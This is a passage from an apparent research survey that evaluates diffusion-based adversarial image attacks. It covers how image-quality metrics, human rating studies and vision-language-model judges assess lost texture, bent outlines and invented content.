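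To settle such cases, people would have to give more than the single label that Song and colleagues asked for with their generated digits. They would also have to say whether they can see the class that the classifier chose. If they can see both classes, the attack has changed the correct answer as well as the classifier's answer.

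## What image-quality metrics measure and where they disagree

Papers on attacks usually report several image-quality scores, which often rank the same attacks differently. Full-reference metrics compare an attacked picture with its original, no-reference metrics score a picture without a reference, and FID compares one set of pictures with another. These metrics respond very differently to missing fur, a bent outline or an invented object.

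### PSNR

PSNR depends on the mean squared error between the original $x$ and the altered picture $x'$ over all $N$ colour values:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\mathrm{RMSE}}$$

RMSE, the square root of the mean squared error, is the typical error in grey levels, on a scale of 0 to 255. A PSNR of 22 decibels means an RMSE of $255/10^{1.1}$, or about 20 levels. Many diffusion-based attacks score below 24.0 decibels, the lowest possible PSNR for a pixel attack that changes each value by at most 16 levels, even though the pixel attack may leave obvious noise.

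PSNR measures how much the pixels changed, but not the kind of change. The table gives the PSNR for four hypothetical cases in a 224 by 224 pixel image.

| Change | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|
| Fur on 30% of the picture turns smooth, with a typical error of 20 levels there | 27.3 |
| An outline 400 pixels long moves by 3 pixels, with an error of 100 levels in that strip | 24.3 |
| Noise changes every value by 16 levels | 24.0 |
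| An invented aircraft covers 5% of the picture, with a typical error of 80 levels there | 23.1 |

The bent outline and the noise get nearly the same score, although they look very different. The missing fur gets the best score of the four because each hair differs only moderately from the coat's average colour.

### SSIM

SSIM compares the two pictures in small overlapping windows. For each window it uses the mean brightness $\mu$, the variance $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{xx'}$, which is high when the two patterns rise and fall together:

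$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + C_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{x'}^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{x'}^2 + C_2)}$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small and prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows.

Suppose a window contains fur with a mean brightness of 120 levels and a standard deviation of 20. If the fur becomes a flat patch of the same average colour, SSIM falls to about 0.13. If the fur instead becomes 20 levels brighter but keeps all its detail, SSIM stays at about 0.99. PSNR is 22.1 decibels in both cases, so SSIM is much better at separating lost texture from a change in lighting.

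But SSIM also depends on the exact position of each hair. If the attack draws equally strong hairs in unrelated places, SSIM falls to about 0.07 and PSNR to 19.1 decibels. Both metrics therefore score a bald patch higher than a convincing coat with hairs in different places.

A bent outline lowers SSIM only in windows that contain the old or new edge, and an invented aircraft lowers it only in windows that overlap it. MS-SSIM, a multi-scale version, repeats the comparison on smaller and smaller copies of the two pictures, which gives more weight to broad structure.

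### LPIPS and DISTS

LPIPS adds up the differences between the two pictures' features across several layers of an image-recognition network:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS} = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w} \bigl\| w_l \odot \bigl(\hat\phi^l_{hw}(x) - \hat\phi^l_{hw}(x')\bigr)\bigr\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat\phi^l_{hw}$ is the feature vector at one position in layer $l$, scaled to length 1, and the layer has $H_l$ by $W_l$ positions. The metric's designers chose the weights $w_l$ to match people's judgements of which of two altered pictures looked closer to an original.

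The early layers of the network used by LPIPS respond mostly to edges and textures, and the later layers to parts of objects. Smoothing a dog's coat changes the texture features wherever there was fur, while bending a leg changes features mainly along the leg. Adding an aircraft that wasn't in the original image can change features in every layer, but only around the aircraft. Because LPIPS averages over positions, an obvious added object in one corner may raise the score less than a mild change to the whole picture.

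DISTS also compares network features, but it treats texture separately from layout. Each filter in the network produces a map of where in the picture it responds. For filter $j$ in layer $l$, let $\mu$ and $\mu'$ be the averages of this map for the two pictures, $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma'^2$ the variances, and $\sigma_{xx'}$ the covariance:

$$\mathrm{DISTS} = 1 - \sum_{l,j}\left[\alpha_{lj}\,\frac{2\mu\mu' + c_1}{\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + c_1} + \beta_{lj}\,\frac{2\sigma_{xx'} + c_2}{\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + c_2}\right]$$

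The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to 1, and lower scores are better.

The averages don't depend on where each hair lies. Suppose a filter that responds to hair has an average of 0.8 on the original. If the attack redraws the coat with different hairs, the average can stay at 0.8, and the ratio computed from the averages stays at 1. If the attack smooths the coat and the average falls to 0.1, this ratio drops to about 0.25. So DISTS can give the redrawn coat a better score than the smooth one, the reverse of how PSNR and SSIM rank them.

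The ratio that contains the covariance compares the maps position by position, so it responds to bent outlines and added objects. DISTS looks like the best of these four metrics for detecting erased fur, although new texture elsewhere could partly hide the loss.

### NIQE and BRISQUE

NIQE and BRISQUE don't use the original. Both measure how far each pixel differs from its surroundings:

$$n_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij} - \mu_{ij}}{\sigma_{ij} + 1}$$

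where $\mu_{ij}$ and $\sigma_{ij}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the brightness around the pixel. In good photographs these values follow a characteristic bell-shaped distribution, and blur, noise or heavy compression changes its shape. Both metrics describe the shape with 36 numbers.

NIQE computes these numbers for many patches of the picture, takes their mean $\nu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and measures the distance from the corresponding values $\nu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ for a collection of good photographs:

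$$\mathrm{NIQE} = \sqrt{(\nu - \nu_0)^{\top}\left(\frac{\Sigma + \Sigma_0}{2}\right)^{-1}(\nu - \nu_0)}$$

BRISQUE feeds the numbers for the whole picture into a regression model trained on people's ratings of distorted photographs. Lower is better for both.

Missing fur may worsen these scores if the smooth area it leaves resembles blur, but neither metric can distinguish a damaged coat from a naturally short one. A bent leg or an invented aircraft may not affect the scores if it is cleanly drawn, because its statistics can be normal.

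Zhao and colleagues use two other no-reference metrics, HyperIQA and TReS. These are neural networks trained to predict people's quality ratings, and they have the same limitation.

### FID

To compute FID, a program passes every picture through the classifier Inception-v3 and records 2,048 features for each. It then compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features in the two sets:

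$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

$\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. FID is a distance between two bell curves fitted to the data. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) points out that sets with quite different features can receive the same score if their means and covariances match.

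FID compares sets of pictures, not each attacked picture with its original. If a dog's fur disappears in one picture out of 1,000, moving that picture's features by 10 units, the average for the set moves by only 0.01. FID therefore can't show that one picture lost its texture. It changes noticeably only if many pictures change, and mainly if their features move in a similar direction.

The same limit applies to bent outlines. An invented aircraft may have even less effect, because a collection of photographs can contain aircraft anyway.

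### The same attacks under seven metrics

Chen, Cheng and colleagues made the broadest comparison, scoring several attacks on the 1,000 ImageNet-Compatible pictures. The table below includes APA-SG (another version of APA) and their own attack, Latent-ZOsignSGD, with up to 720 queries per picture. Scores for the surrogate-based attacks are averages over nine surrogates.

| Pictures | PSNR ↑ | SSIM ↑ | LPIPS ↓ | DISTS ↓ | NIQE ↓ | BRISQUE ↓ | FID ↓ |
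|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | – | – | – | – | 5.64 | 17.58 | 57.8 |
| Latent-ZOsignSGD | 23.28 | 0.685 | 0.107 | 0.117 | 5.20 | 16.97 | 59.6 |
| DiffAttack | 22.51 | 0.664 | 0.143 | 0.155 | 5.83 | 18.00 | 65.4 |
| APA-GC | 21.09 | 0.667 | 0.220 | 0.203 | 5.50 | 24.40 | 72.0 |
| APA-SG | 19.48 | 0.650 | 0.250 | 0.197 | 6.16 | 26.90 | 65.2 |
| ACA | 17.96 | 0.565 | 0.386 | 0.259 | 7.52 | 26.47 | 64.8 |
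| NatADiff | 9.06 | 0.179 | 0.738 | 0.410 | 6.74 | 18.06 | 66.1 |

The PSNR scores correspond to typical errors of about 19 grey levels for DiffAttack, 22 for APA-GC and 32 for ACA. LPIPS ranks the attacks in the same order. This ranking fits the published examples, in which DiffAttack stays close to the photographs and ACA redraws whole scenes.

NatADiff generates its pictures from class labels, so its full-reference scores compare two unrelated pictures of the same class. Its LPIPS of 0.738 is therefore a useful reference point for attacks that edit an original picture. ACA is one of these, and its LPIPS of 0.386 is about half of NatADiff's, which is a large distance for an edit.

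APA-GC scores very slightly better than DiffAttack on SSIM but much worse on LPIPS. It also scores worse on the multi-scale version of SSIM, at 0.853 to DiffAttack's 0.888. A likely explanation is that APA-GC preserves about as much of the finest pattern but changes broader structures more. DISTS reverses the order of the two APA versions, but their scores differ by only 0.006.

### Better scores than clean photographs

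APA-GC distorts a brick wall and leaves scribbles on a racetrack, yet its NIQE of 5.50 is better than the 5.64 of the clean photographs. Chen, Cheng and colleagues don't explain this result, but it may follow from how NIQE is calculated. NIQE measures the distance from typical local contrast, and a scribble adds local contrast. If the original tarmac was smoother than most surfaces in NIQE's reference photographs, scribbles could bring the picture's contrast closer to theirs. NIQE doesn't test whether scribbles belong on a racetrack or whether bricks should be straight.

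Image size may also matter. NIQE normally uses patches of 96 by 96 pixels, and only four whole patches fit into a 224 by 224 image. Four patches are far too few to estimate the covariance of 36 features reliably, so a gap of 0.14 may mean little.

APA-GC scores 24.40 on BRISQUE, much worse than the 17.58 of the clean photographs. BRISQUE uses statistics similar to NIQE's, but it is trained on human ratings, which probably led it to associate the combination found in APA-GC's images with visible distortion. The metrics disagree in the opposite direction on NatADiff, whose BRISQUE score is close to that of the clean photographs while its NIQE score is clearly worse.

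APA-GC is not the only attack with this result. Latent-ZOsignSGD scores better than the clean photographs on both metrics, and so does Latent-SignHunter, another attack in the same paper, with a NIQE of 5.56 and a BRISQUE of 14.90. One possible reason is that the diffusion model removes compression marks or other small flaws from the photographs, which could make a picture more typical but not more faithful to the original.

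Conclusions about ACA's image quality depend heavily on which no-reference metric a paper uses. ACA's images score far worse than the clean images on NIQE and BRISQUE, but not on the metrics used in the ACA paper.

### Why ACA has a low FID

ACA has the lowest FID of the surrogate-based attacks in the table, at 64.8, but DiffAttack's average is only 0.6 higher, and Chen and colleagues report scores for DiffAttack from 62.3 to 73.3 depending on the surrogate. Although the two attacks are roughly level on FID, ACA's LPIPS is 2.7 times DiffAttack's and the worst of the surrogate-based attacks that edit a photograph.

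ACA can have a large LPIPS distance and still a low FID because it replaces content with other natural-looking content. If it changes the sky behind a van and redraws the road, the LPIPS distance from that photograph is large. FID compares whole sets of images, and the set still contains vans, roads and skies, so its average features can remain much the same. NatADiff is the extreme case, with an FID of only 66.1 even though its pictures share only their classes with the photographs.

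FID and LPIPS also disagree about two older attacks in the original tests of DiffAttack. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, NCF, which changes colours, had an FID of 70.9 and an LPIPS of 0.383. The pixel attack S²I-FGSM had a worse FID of 79.8 but a much better LPIPS of 0.157. This may be because noise shifts the features of every picture in a similar direction, which moves the average, while colour changes differ from picture to picture and partly cancel out.

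FID and LPIPS agree more closely when the kind of damage stays the same. Across DiffAttack's nine surrogates, both scores are lowest for Inception-v3 and highest for ConvNeXt, and their rank correlation is about 0.83. FID is therefore more useful for comparing mild and strong versions of one attack than for comparing ACA with DiffAttack.

DiffAttack got its best FID score when it attacked Inception-v3. This also eases the worry that, because FID uses that network's features, attacks on it would get unfairly bad scores.

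### Why clean photographs score 57.8

Chen and colleagues calculate FID between the 1,000 test pictures and the ImageNet validation set. The untouched pictures already score 57.8, so each attack's effect is the increase over that score. The increase is 7.6 points for DiffAttack, 7.0 for ACA, 14.2 for APA-GC and 1.8 for Latent-ZOsignSGD.

A raw FID score can be very misleading without the clean images' score for comparison. With ResNet-50 surrogates, DiffAttack's FID (lower is better) was 20.6 on 1,000 bird photographs from the CUB-200-2011 collection and 62.6 on the ImageNet-Compatible pictures. But the clean bird photographs already scored 11.1, so the attack added 9.5 points for the birds and only 4.8 for the other pictures.

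Even the excess is only a rough measure of damage, because FID is a squared distance from the reference set, not from the originals. Suppose the clean pictures' average features lie 7.6 units from the reference set's, and the covariances are equal. The FID is then $7.6^2$, or 57.8. If an attack moves the average 1 unit directly away from the reference, the FID rises to 74.0. Moving it 1 unit sideways gives 58.8, and moving it 1 unit towards the reference gives 43.6.

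An attack can therefore damage pictures and still improve their FID if it makes them more typical of the reference set. In practice, when attacked images have had a lower FID than clean ones, the difference has been marginal. PerC-AL, an attack that limits visible colour differences, scored 57.7 in one of the DiffAttack tests, and the lowest score among the attacks by Chen, Cheng and colleagues was 57.6.

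Some of the 57.8 score presumably reflects real differences in content, since the test pictures don't come from ImageNet. But the small number of pictures also raises it.

### Bias from small samples

FID uses 2,048 features, but a sample of 1,000 pictures can vary in at most 999 independent directions, even if the full population varies in all 2,048. In the same way, two points in a plane can vary only along the line between them. *MIND* (2026), which proposes a different distance, explains that the covariance estimated from so few pictures is incomplete, which causes numerical and statistical problems. FID counts the missing variation as a difference from the reference set, so even a perfectly representative sample scores above zero.

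*Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the designers of ACA and DiffAttack) proves that, for normally distributed features, this bias is proportional to $d^2/n$ in the worst case, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of pictures. Once the sample is large enough, halving it roughly doubles the bias.

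*Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026) found that reducing the sample of generated pictures from 50,000 to 25,000 raised FID by 0.66 on average. If the bias kept growing in proportion to $1/n$, it would be about 33 points with 1,000 pictures. This estimate is rough, because the pictures were different and the rule is unreliable for samples smaller than the number of features. Still, it suggests that sample size could account for a substantial part of the 57.8.

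A constant bias would not affect rankings. In the same test, halving the sample did not change the order of the methods. The attack comparisons also use the same number of pictures for each attack, so much of the bias should cancel out.

The bias may not cancel completely, because it depends on the images as well as their number. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) constructs two examples in which the set that is truly closer to the reference usually gets the worse estimated FID. The paper also proves that no estimator of FID is unbiased for every distribution. The 0.6-point gap between ACA and DiffAttack is therefore weak evidence that one attack preserves images better than the other.

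### Corrections and alternatives

Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, reduce the bias by extrapolation. They compute FID at several sample sizes $n$, plot it against $1/n$, and extend the line to $1/n = 0$, which represents an unlimited sample. If the score is 8 with 10,000 pictures and 6.5 with 20,000, the corrected score is $2 \times 6.5 - 8 = 5$.

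This correction works well for large samples but probably won't help a test with 1,000 pictures. According to *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, the remaining worst-case bias is proportional to $d^3/n^2$. Ignoring constants, that is $d/n$ times the original bias, or about 1/24 of it with 50,000 pictures. With 1,000 pictures, $d/n$ is about 2, so the theory gives no reason to expect an improvement.

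In a test on medical images, *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) similarly found that extrapolating from 150 images closed only 36% of the gap to the full-sample score.

The more accurate estimators in *Sample-Optimal Estimation* also need more pictures than the attack papers use. The paper's tests on ImageNet generators start at 10,000 pictures, where one of the new methods was about as accurate as the older extrapolation was with 50,000.

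A different metric, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), avoids the bias. It measures the similarity of two feature lists $a$ and $b$ with

$$k(a,b) = \left(\frac{a^{\top}b}{d} + 1\right)^3$$

and then compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets:

$$\mathrm{KID} = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ come from different pictures in one set, and $b$ and $b'$ from different pictures in the other. The estimate is unbiased even for small samples, although it can be noisy. KID would therefore suit a test with 1,000 pictures better than FID.

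KID still depends on the features Inception-v3 extracts. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) trained an image generator to improve Inception-based scores and showed that the scores could keep improving without the images looking better. It recommends using several feature networks and having people check the results.

*APEX* (2026) describes alternatives that use either features from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, or wavelets, which split a picture into patterns of different sizes without a neural network. The wavelet version might respond more directly to missing texture, but it still compares sets of pictures, so it couldn't identify which picture had lost texture, such as fur.

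### Scores from different papers

DiffAttack has received several FID scores, and only some of them are comparable.

| Source | Surrogate | DiffAttack FID | Score without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 62.6 | 57.8 (clean photographs) |
| Chen, Cheng and colleagues | Average of nine | 65.4 | 57.8 (clean photographs) |
| Zhao and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 62.60 | Not reported |
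| Shaar and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 48.96 | 34.57 (encoded and decoded) |

The first two agree. Chen and colleagues report a separate FID for each of the nine surrogates, and the average is 65.4. Chen, Cheng and colleagues also say they used DiffAttack's reference statistics.

The score of 48.96 from Shaar and colleagues almost certainly comes from a different setup. Even their encoded and decoded pictures scored far below the 57.8 of untouched photographs in the DiffAttack tests. They drew their own 1,000 pictures from ImageNet and don't name the reference set. The gap could come from a different reference set or from test pictures that resemble the ImageNet validation set more closely.

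Image libraries can also produce very different FID scores because they resize pictures in different ways, according to the review *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021). This matters here because a program has to enlarge the attacked pictures to 299 by 299 pixels, the size Inception-v3 normally takes.

The figures in Zhao and colleagues' paper are harder to interpret. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, their attack, ObjectAdv, has an FID of 26.79, which is 31 points below the clean score of 57.8 in the DiffAttack tests. ObjectAdv makes fairly small changes, so its images should score close to 57.8 against the same reference set. The lower score suggests that the paper used a different reference set, perhaps the original photographs.

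Yet the same table gives DiffAttack FID scores of 62.60 with ResNet-50 and 63.90 with VGG-19, the same values that Chen and colleagues published for the ImageNet validation set. All six FID scores for DiffAttack and VENOM, another diffusion-based attack, end in a zero, compared with three of the other 21. This would be expected if Zhao and colleagues had copied those six scores from papers that give only one decimal place.

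That would mean the table mixes two protocols, but this is an inference. Zhao and colleagues don't state their reference set, and their DiffAttack score for ViT-B is 65.40 rather than the published 66.4. They also use FID to decide which attacked pictures count as successes, so the reference set affects the success counts as well as the quality comparison.

Other scores in the same table show that a low FID can mean little. AdvDiff's FID of 43.23 is the best after the two versions of ObjectAdv, but its LPIPS of 0.698 is almost as high as NatADiff's score for unrelated pictures.

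Full-reference metrics need no separate reference set, but their scores still aren't perfectly comparable between papers. Three papers report similar PSNR scores for DiffAttack (22.5, 22.7 and 23.3 decibels), but one reports an SSIM of 0.664 and the other two about 0.76. The papers may have used different SSIM settings, such as the window size or the treatment of colour.

LPIPS has a similar problem, which affects the earlier estimate of the autoencoder's damage. That estimate used the LPIPS of 0.118 that Shaar and colleagues measured for encoding and decoding alone. But Chen, Cheng and colleagues report 0.077 for Latent-SimBA, a weak attack that includes encoding, inversion and decoding with settings close to DiffAttack's. In their measurements, these steps alone probably add no more than 0.077, so DiffAttack's edits would account for at least 0.066 of its total LPIPS of 0.143. The autoencoder's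 share may therefore be much smaller than estimated earlier.

ObjectAdv also does well on the full-reference metrics, with an LPIPS of 0.053 against 0.137 for DiffAttack, so FID isn't the only evidence that it changes pictures less. Its PSNR of 28.1 decibels is surprisingly high, though. ObjectAdv combines the original and attacked latents, so the whole picture should still pass through the autoencoder, which by itself reduced PSNR to 26.0 decibels in Shaar and colleagues' test. The two tests may have used different pictures, ObjectAdv may have a better autoencoder, or Zhao and colleagues may have compared the attacked pictures with reconstructions instead of the photographs.

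## Judging the images by eye

Most papers on these attacks print example pictures as well as scores. Jiang, Chen and colleagues, who designed APA, explain in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) that metrics cannot fully measure how well an attack preserves a photograph's appearance. A few papers also ask people outside the research team to judge the pictures.

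### Side-by-side figures

A typical figure shows a few photographs next to the versions made by several attacks. This makes it easy to see large changes such as a redrawn background, a strange colour or an extra aircraft.

Missing fur is much harder to see, because the pictures are small. If a picture 224 pixels wide takes up 2 centimetres of the page, an ordinary screen shows it about 75 pixels wide, so each screen pixel averages about nine pixels of the picture. If neighbouring pixels in the fur varied independently, the averaging would reduce the fur's contrast to a third. A hairy coat and a smooth one could then look much the same. Zooming in helps only if the file contains the pictures at full size.

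A bigger problem is that researchers choose which pictures to print. In *VENOM*, Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025) judged nearly half the pictures from two rival attacks, SD-NAE and AdvDiffuser, to be invalid. At that rate, a set of 2,330 pictures, the size they used, would still contain more than 1,000 good ones. A researcher could always pick six good pictures from such a set, even though six chosen at random would all be good only one time in 64 if half the set were damaged.

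The example images printed in a paper usually favour that paper's own attack. Jiang and colleagues write that their attack, APA, makes only subtle, natural adjustments, mainly in the background, while ACA disrupts the structure of the original image. But examples in a rival paper by Chen, Cheng and colleagues show APA warping a brick wall. Both sets of examples may be genuine, but they don't show how often the damage occurs.

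The main figure in *VENOM* has a better design. It shows attacks that generate pictures from scratch, which normally leave no original for comparison. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues gave every attack the same starting noise and class name, and they also show the picture this noise produces without an attack. They report strong distortions from AdvDiff and excessive denoising in some of AdvDiffuser's pictures. However, they marked the corrupted results themselves, with red borders, and don't explain how they counted the invalid pictures.

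Examples can also misrepresent a whole set. For attacks on existing photographs, Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues write that the results of every method look almost identical to the originals. But they report an LPIPS distance of 0.712 for AdvDiff, about the same as between unrelated pictures of the same class. Either the printed examples were unusually good, or the score was calculated from the wrong pictures.

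### Enlarged crops and difference images

An enlarged crop lets the reader see whether individual hairs are still there, but it hides the rest of the picture, so the reader can't judge a dog's paws from a sharp crop of its face. Most software also blends neighbouring pixels when it enlarges a picture, which makes all fur look softer. Enlarging each pixel into a square of a single colour avoids this.

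A difference image shows where the attack changed the picture. A program subtracts the original from the attacked picture, multiplies the size of each difference by a factor such as 10, and displays the result. This can expose changes too faint to notice otherwise, but it can't show whether texture was lost. Write $m$ for a smooth patch of colour and $h$ for a pattern of hairs. Erasing the hairs and adding them to a smooth patch give the same difference image:

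$$|m - (m+h)| = |h| = |(m+h) - m|$$

If the attack instead replaces the hairs with equally strong ones in unrelated places, the typical difference is about 1.4 times as large, though the coat may still look convincing.

Amplification can also make harmless changes look serious. The autoencoder alone causes a typical error of about 13 grey levels. Multiplying by 10 turns this into a clearly visible grey of 130, and any change above 25 levels appears pure white. A difference image therefore needs a second one beside it that shows the reconstruction baseline.

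A map of local contrast would be better for finding missing fur. A program could measure the standard deviation of brightness in small windows of both pictures and subtract the attacked picture's values from the original's. Positive values would mark the places where the attacked picture has less texture than the original.

### Three questions for a viewer

Researchers can ask viewers whether the image still shows the same object, whether it looks like a real photograph, or whether it differs from the original. If an attack smooths a dog's fur, viewers will still recognise a dog and may take the image for a slightly soft photograph, but a viewer who sees the original beside it will probably notice the change.

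Song, Kushman and colleagues asked only the first question when they had workers label generated digits. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), which used a generative adversarial network, asked the first two separately. In the first test, three workers labelled each of 4,800 attacked pictures of scenes and objects, and the majority label was correct for 99.2% of them.

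In the second test, workers had to say whether pictures were real or generated. They called 74.3% of the pictures from one version of the attack real, and 70.8% from the other. More than a quarter of the pictures therefore looked generated to them, although almost all had kept their labels.

The attack caused little of this, since workers also called only 74.7% of the generator's unattacked pictures real. That comparison helps separate the attack's effect from the generator's own flaws. A reconstruction baseline serves the same purpose for attacks that edit photographs.

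Viewing time may matter as well, because a few seconds is enough to notice an unnatural colour but perhaps not to examine fine detail such as fur. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), 598 workers saw pairs of pictures, one clean and one attacked, for three seconds and chose the more realistic. They chose the attacked picture 47.6% of the time for cAdv, which changes colours, and 43.3% for tAdv, which changes texture. A score of 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference.

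The user studies described earlier, by Shaar and colleagues and by Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, come closer to answering the third question, but many attack papers have no human study. According to the literature review in *SCOOTER*, the papers on DiffAttack, ACA and AdvDiffuser all relied on automatic metrics. The main texts of the papers on VENOM and APA don't report any ratings by outside viewers either. According to the same review, the papers on AdvDiff and on AdvPP, a 2024 attack by Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, did use human raters, but none of the earlier studies properly measured whether people notice the changes.

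### Ratings from 346 people

The human study in *SCOOTER* is much larger. It covered three colour attacks and three diffusion-based ones, with a separate group of 50 to 74 people for each attack. Every participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 attacked pictures from "definitely modified" (−2) to "definitely real" (+2). They saw one picture at a time, chosen at random, so they usually couldn't compare an attacked picture with its original. The study therefore addressed the second question, whether a picture looks real.

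The researchers screened participants for colour blindness, tested whether they understood the task, and excluded those who failed at least two of six attention checks. They also used an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. The test assumes that the average ratings of real and attacked pictures differ by more than 0.2 points, and an attack passes only if the data rule out such a difference in both directions. The researchers chose 0.2 because, in simulations with random groups of 50 raters, the average rating for real photographs alone varied by up to about that much.

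None of the attacks passed. The table sorts them by the gap between the two averages. The last column gives ratings from GPT-4o, a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input.

| Attack | Attacked pictures | Real photographs | Gap | GPT-4o, attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP (diffusion) | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 0.50 |
| ACA (diffusion) | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | −0.63 |
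| SemAdv (colour) | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | −0.91 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | −1.51 |
| cAdv (colour) | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | −1.41 |
| NCF (colour) | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | −1.50 |

Even AdvPP's gap is more than five times the limit. AdvPP and ACA also made people less sure about the real photographs, so the gap is a better guide than the rating of the attacked pictures alone. Participants in those two groups took about 23 minutes on average, compared with 18 or 19 in the others.

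These results partly support the claim by Chen, Li and colleagues, who printed ACA's images beside those of five rival attacks, that ACA's looked the most natural. The raters also rated ACA above cAdv and NCF, but they put it roughly level with SemAdv, a much simpler attack that shifts an image's colours.

Which attack rates better can depend on whether people judge realism or closeness to the original. People found ACA's images more realistic than DiffAttack's, but DiffAttack's stay much closer to the originals, both by LPIPS and in the user study by Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues. A redrawn scene can look fairly real to someone who has never seen the original photograph, while an odd texture can make a faithful copy look edited.

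Missing texture may well have counted against DiffAttack. *SCOOTER* reports that DiffAttack mainly changes edges in the background, and that its images often have "unrealistically smooth textures" or badly damaged writing. This is the clearest independent report of missing texture in DiffAttack's images. *SCOOTER* also reports that AdvPP sharpens edges and deforms backgrounds, and that ACA often makes the main object look abstract.

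But these descriptions are the researchers' own. The raters gave only a number, so nobody knows whether smooth fur, damaged writing or something else made them suspicious. Their instructions included examples of recolouring, noise and sharpened edges, but not of missing texture. They were also told that real photographs from the early 2000s might look unclear. If anything, these instructions probably made the raters more forgiving of lost detail.

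Other parts of the design may have made DiffAttack look worse. The real photographs kept their original dimensions, while DiffAttack's pictures were only 224 by 224 pixels. No group rated photographs that had gone through the same resizing and reconstruction without an attack, so some of the suspicion may come from those steps. The attacked classifier had also been trained to resist pixel attacks, which may have required stronger edits than usual. This could help explain why cAdv did so much worse here than in the three-second test.

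The researchers also used the ratings to check 15 full-reference metrics on individual pictures. TOPIQ's scores matched the ratings best for all three diffusion-based attacks, but their rank correlation was only 0.27 for DiffAttack, 0.14 for ACA and 0.10 for AdvPP, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since each rated DiffAttack picture received only about two ratings on average. But AdvPP's pictures received about ten each, and the correlation was even lower. For now, a good full-reference score is weak evidence that a particular picture will look real to people.

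### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model is far cheaper than human raters. *SCOOTER* puts the cost of a human study at about £215 per attack, and of having GPT-4o rate nearly 3,000 pictures at about $4.90. GPT-4o received instructions similar to those given to the human raters, saw each picture separately and returned only a number.

GPT-4o ranked the attacks by the gap in the same order as people did, except that it put DiffAttack last instead of fourth. GPT-4o and people agreed less on individual attacks. GPT-4o gave a negative rating to 88.7% of DiffAttack's pictures and 61.4% of ACA's, but to only 29.5% of AdvPP's. On average it considered AdvPP's pictures probably real, while people leaned towards calling them modified. A researcher who used GPT-4o alone would have concluded that AdvPP was much harder to notice than it was.

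GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones may do much better, but they would still be taking a test that measured overall realism, not fine texture. GPT-4o might have succeeded with DiffAttack because it detected smooth surfaces, but it could also have responded to damaged writing or low resolution. The test also gave it no original to compare the fur with.

Testing whether a model can judge texture would require pairs of pictures that differ only in how much the fur has been smoothed, by known amounts. Researchers would compare which picture people and models rate as more detailed at each level of smoothing. Until a model passes such a test, its ratings are better suited to finding obvious failures than to confirming that an attack preserves fur.

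### An inspection procedure

The following procedure avoids most of these problems for attacks that edit a photograph.

1. Fix the attack's settings, then choose 50 photographs at random from the whole test set. Use the same photographs for every attack. If none of the 50 results shows a certain kind of damage, the true rate is probably below 6%. With six pictures, it could still be as high as 39%.
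2. Prepare the original, the reconstruction baseline and the attacked picture at the same size. If the attack shrinks its input, keep the full-size original as well, so that the loss from resizing stays visible.
3. Mark three crops on each original before looking at the attacked picture: one on fur or another fine texture, one on the object's edge and one on the background. Use the same positions in all versions, and enlarge them by repeating pixels.
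4. Show viewers the attacked picture alone, at full size. Ask them to name the object and say whether the picture looks like a real photograph. Do this first, because they can't forget the original once they have seen it. Have other viewers answer the same questions about the baseline.
5. Show the original beside the baseline and the attacked picture, without revealing which of the two is which. Ask viewers to give each version separate marks from 0 to 3 for lost detail, changed shape and added content.
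6. Subtract the baseline's marks from the attacked picture's. Report how many pictures received each mark, along with the average, and publish all 50 sets.

Viewers who mark an image for added content should also answer the earlier question of whether they can see the class that the classifier chose. Collins and colleagues kept the weight of NatADiff's two-class prompt low because larger weights sometimes put the wrong class into the picture.

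Separate marks also distinguish between images that could get the same overall quality score. A dog with smooth fur and a correct outline might get 3 for lost detail and 0 for stylisation and distorted shape, while a dog with sharp, detailed fur and a bent leg might get 3 for distorted shape and 0 for the other two.

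## Why a high success rate can hide damaged images

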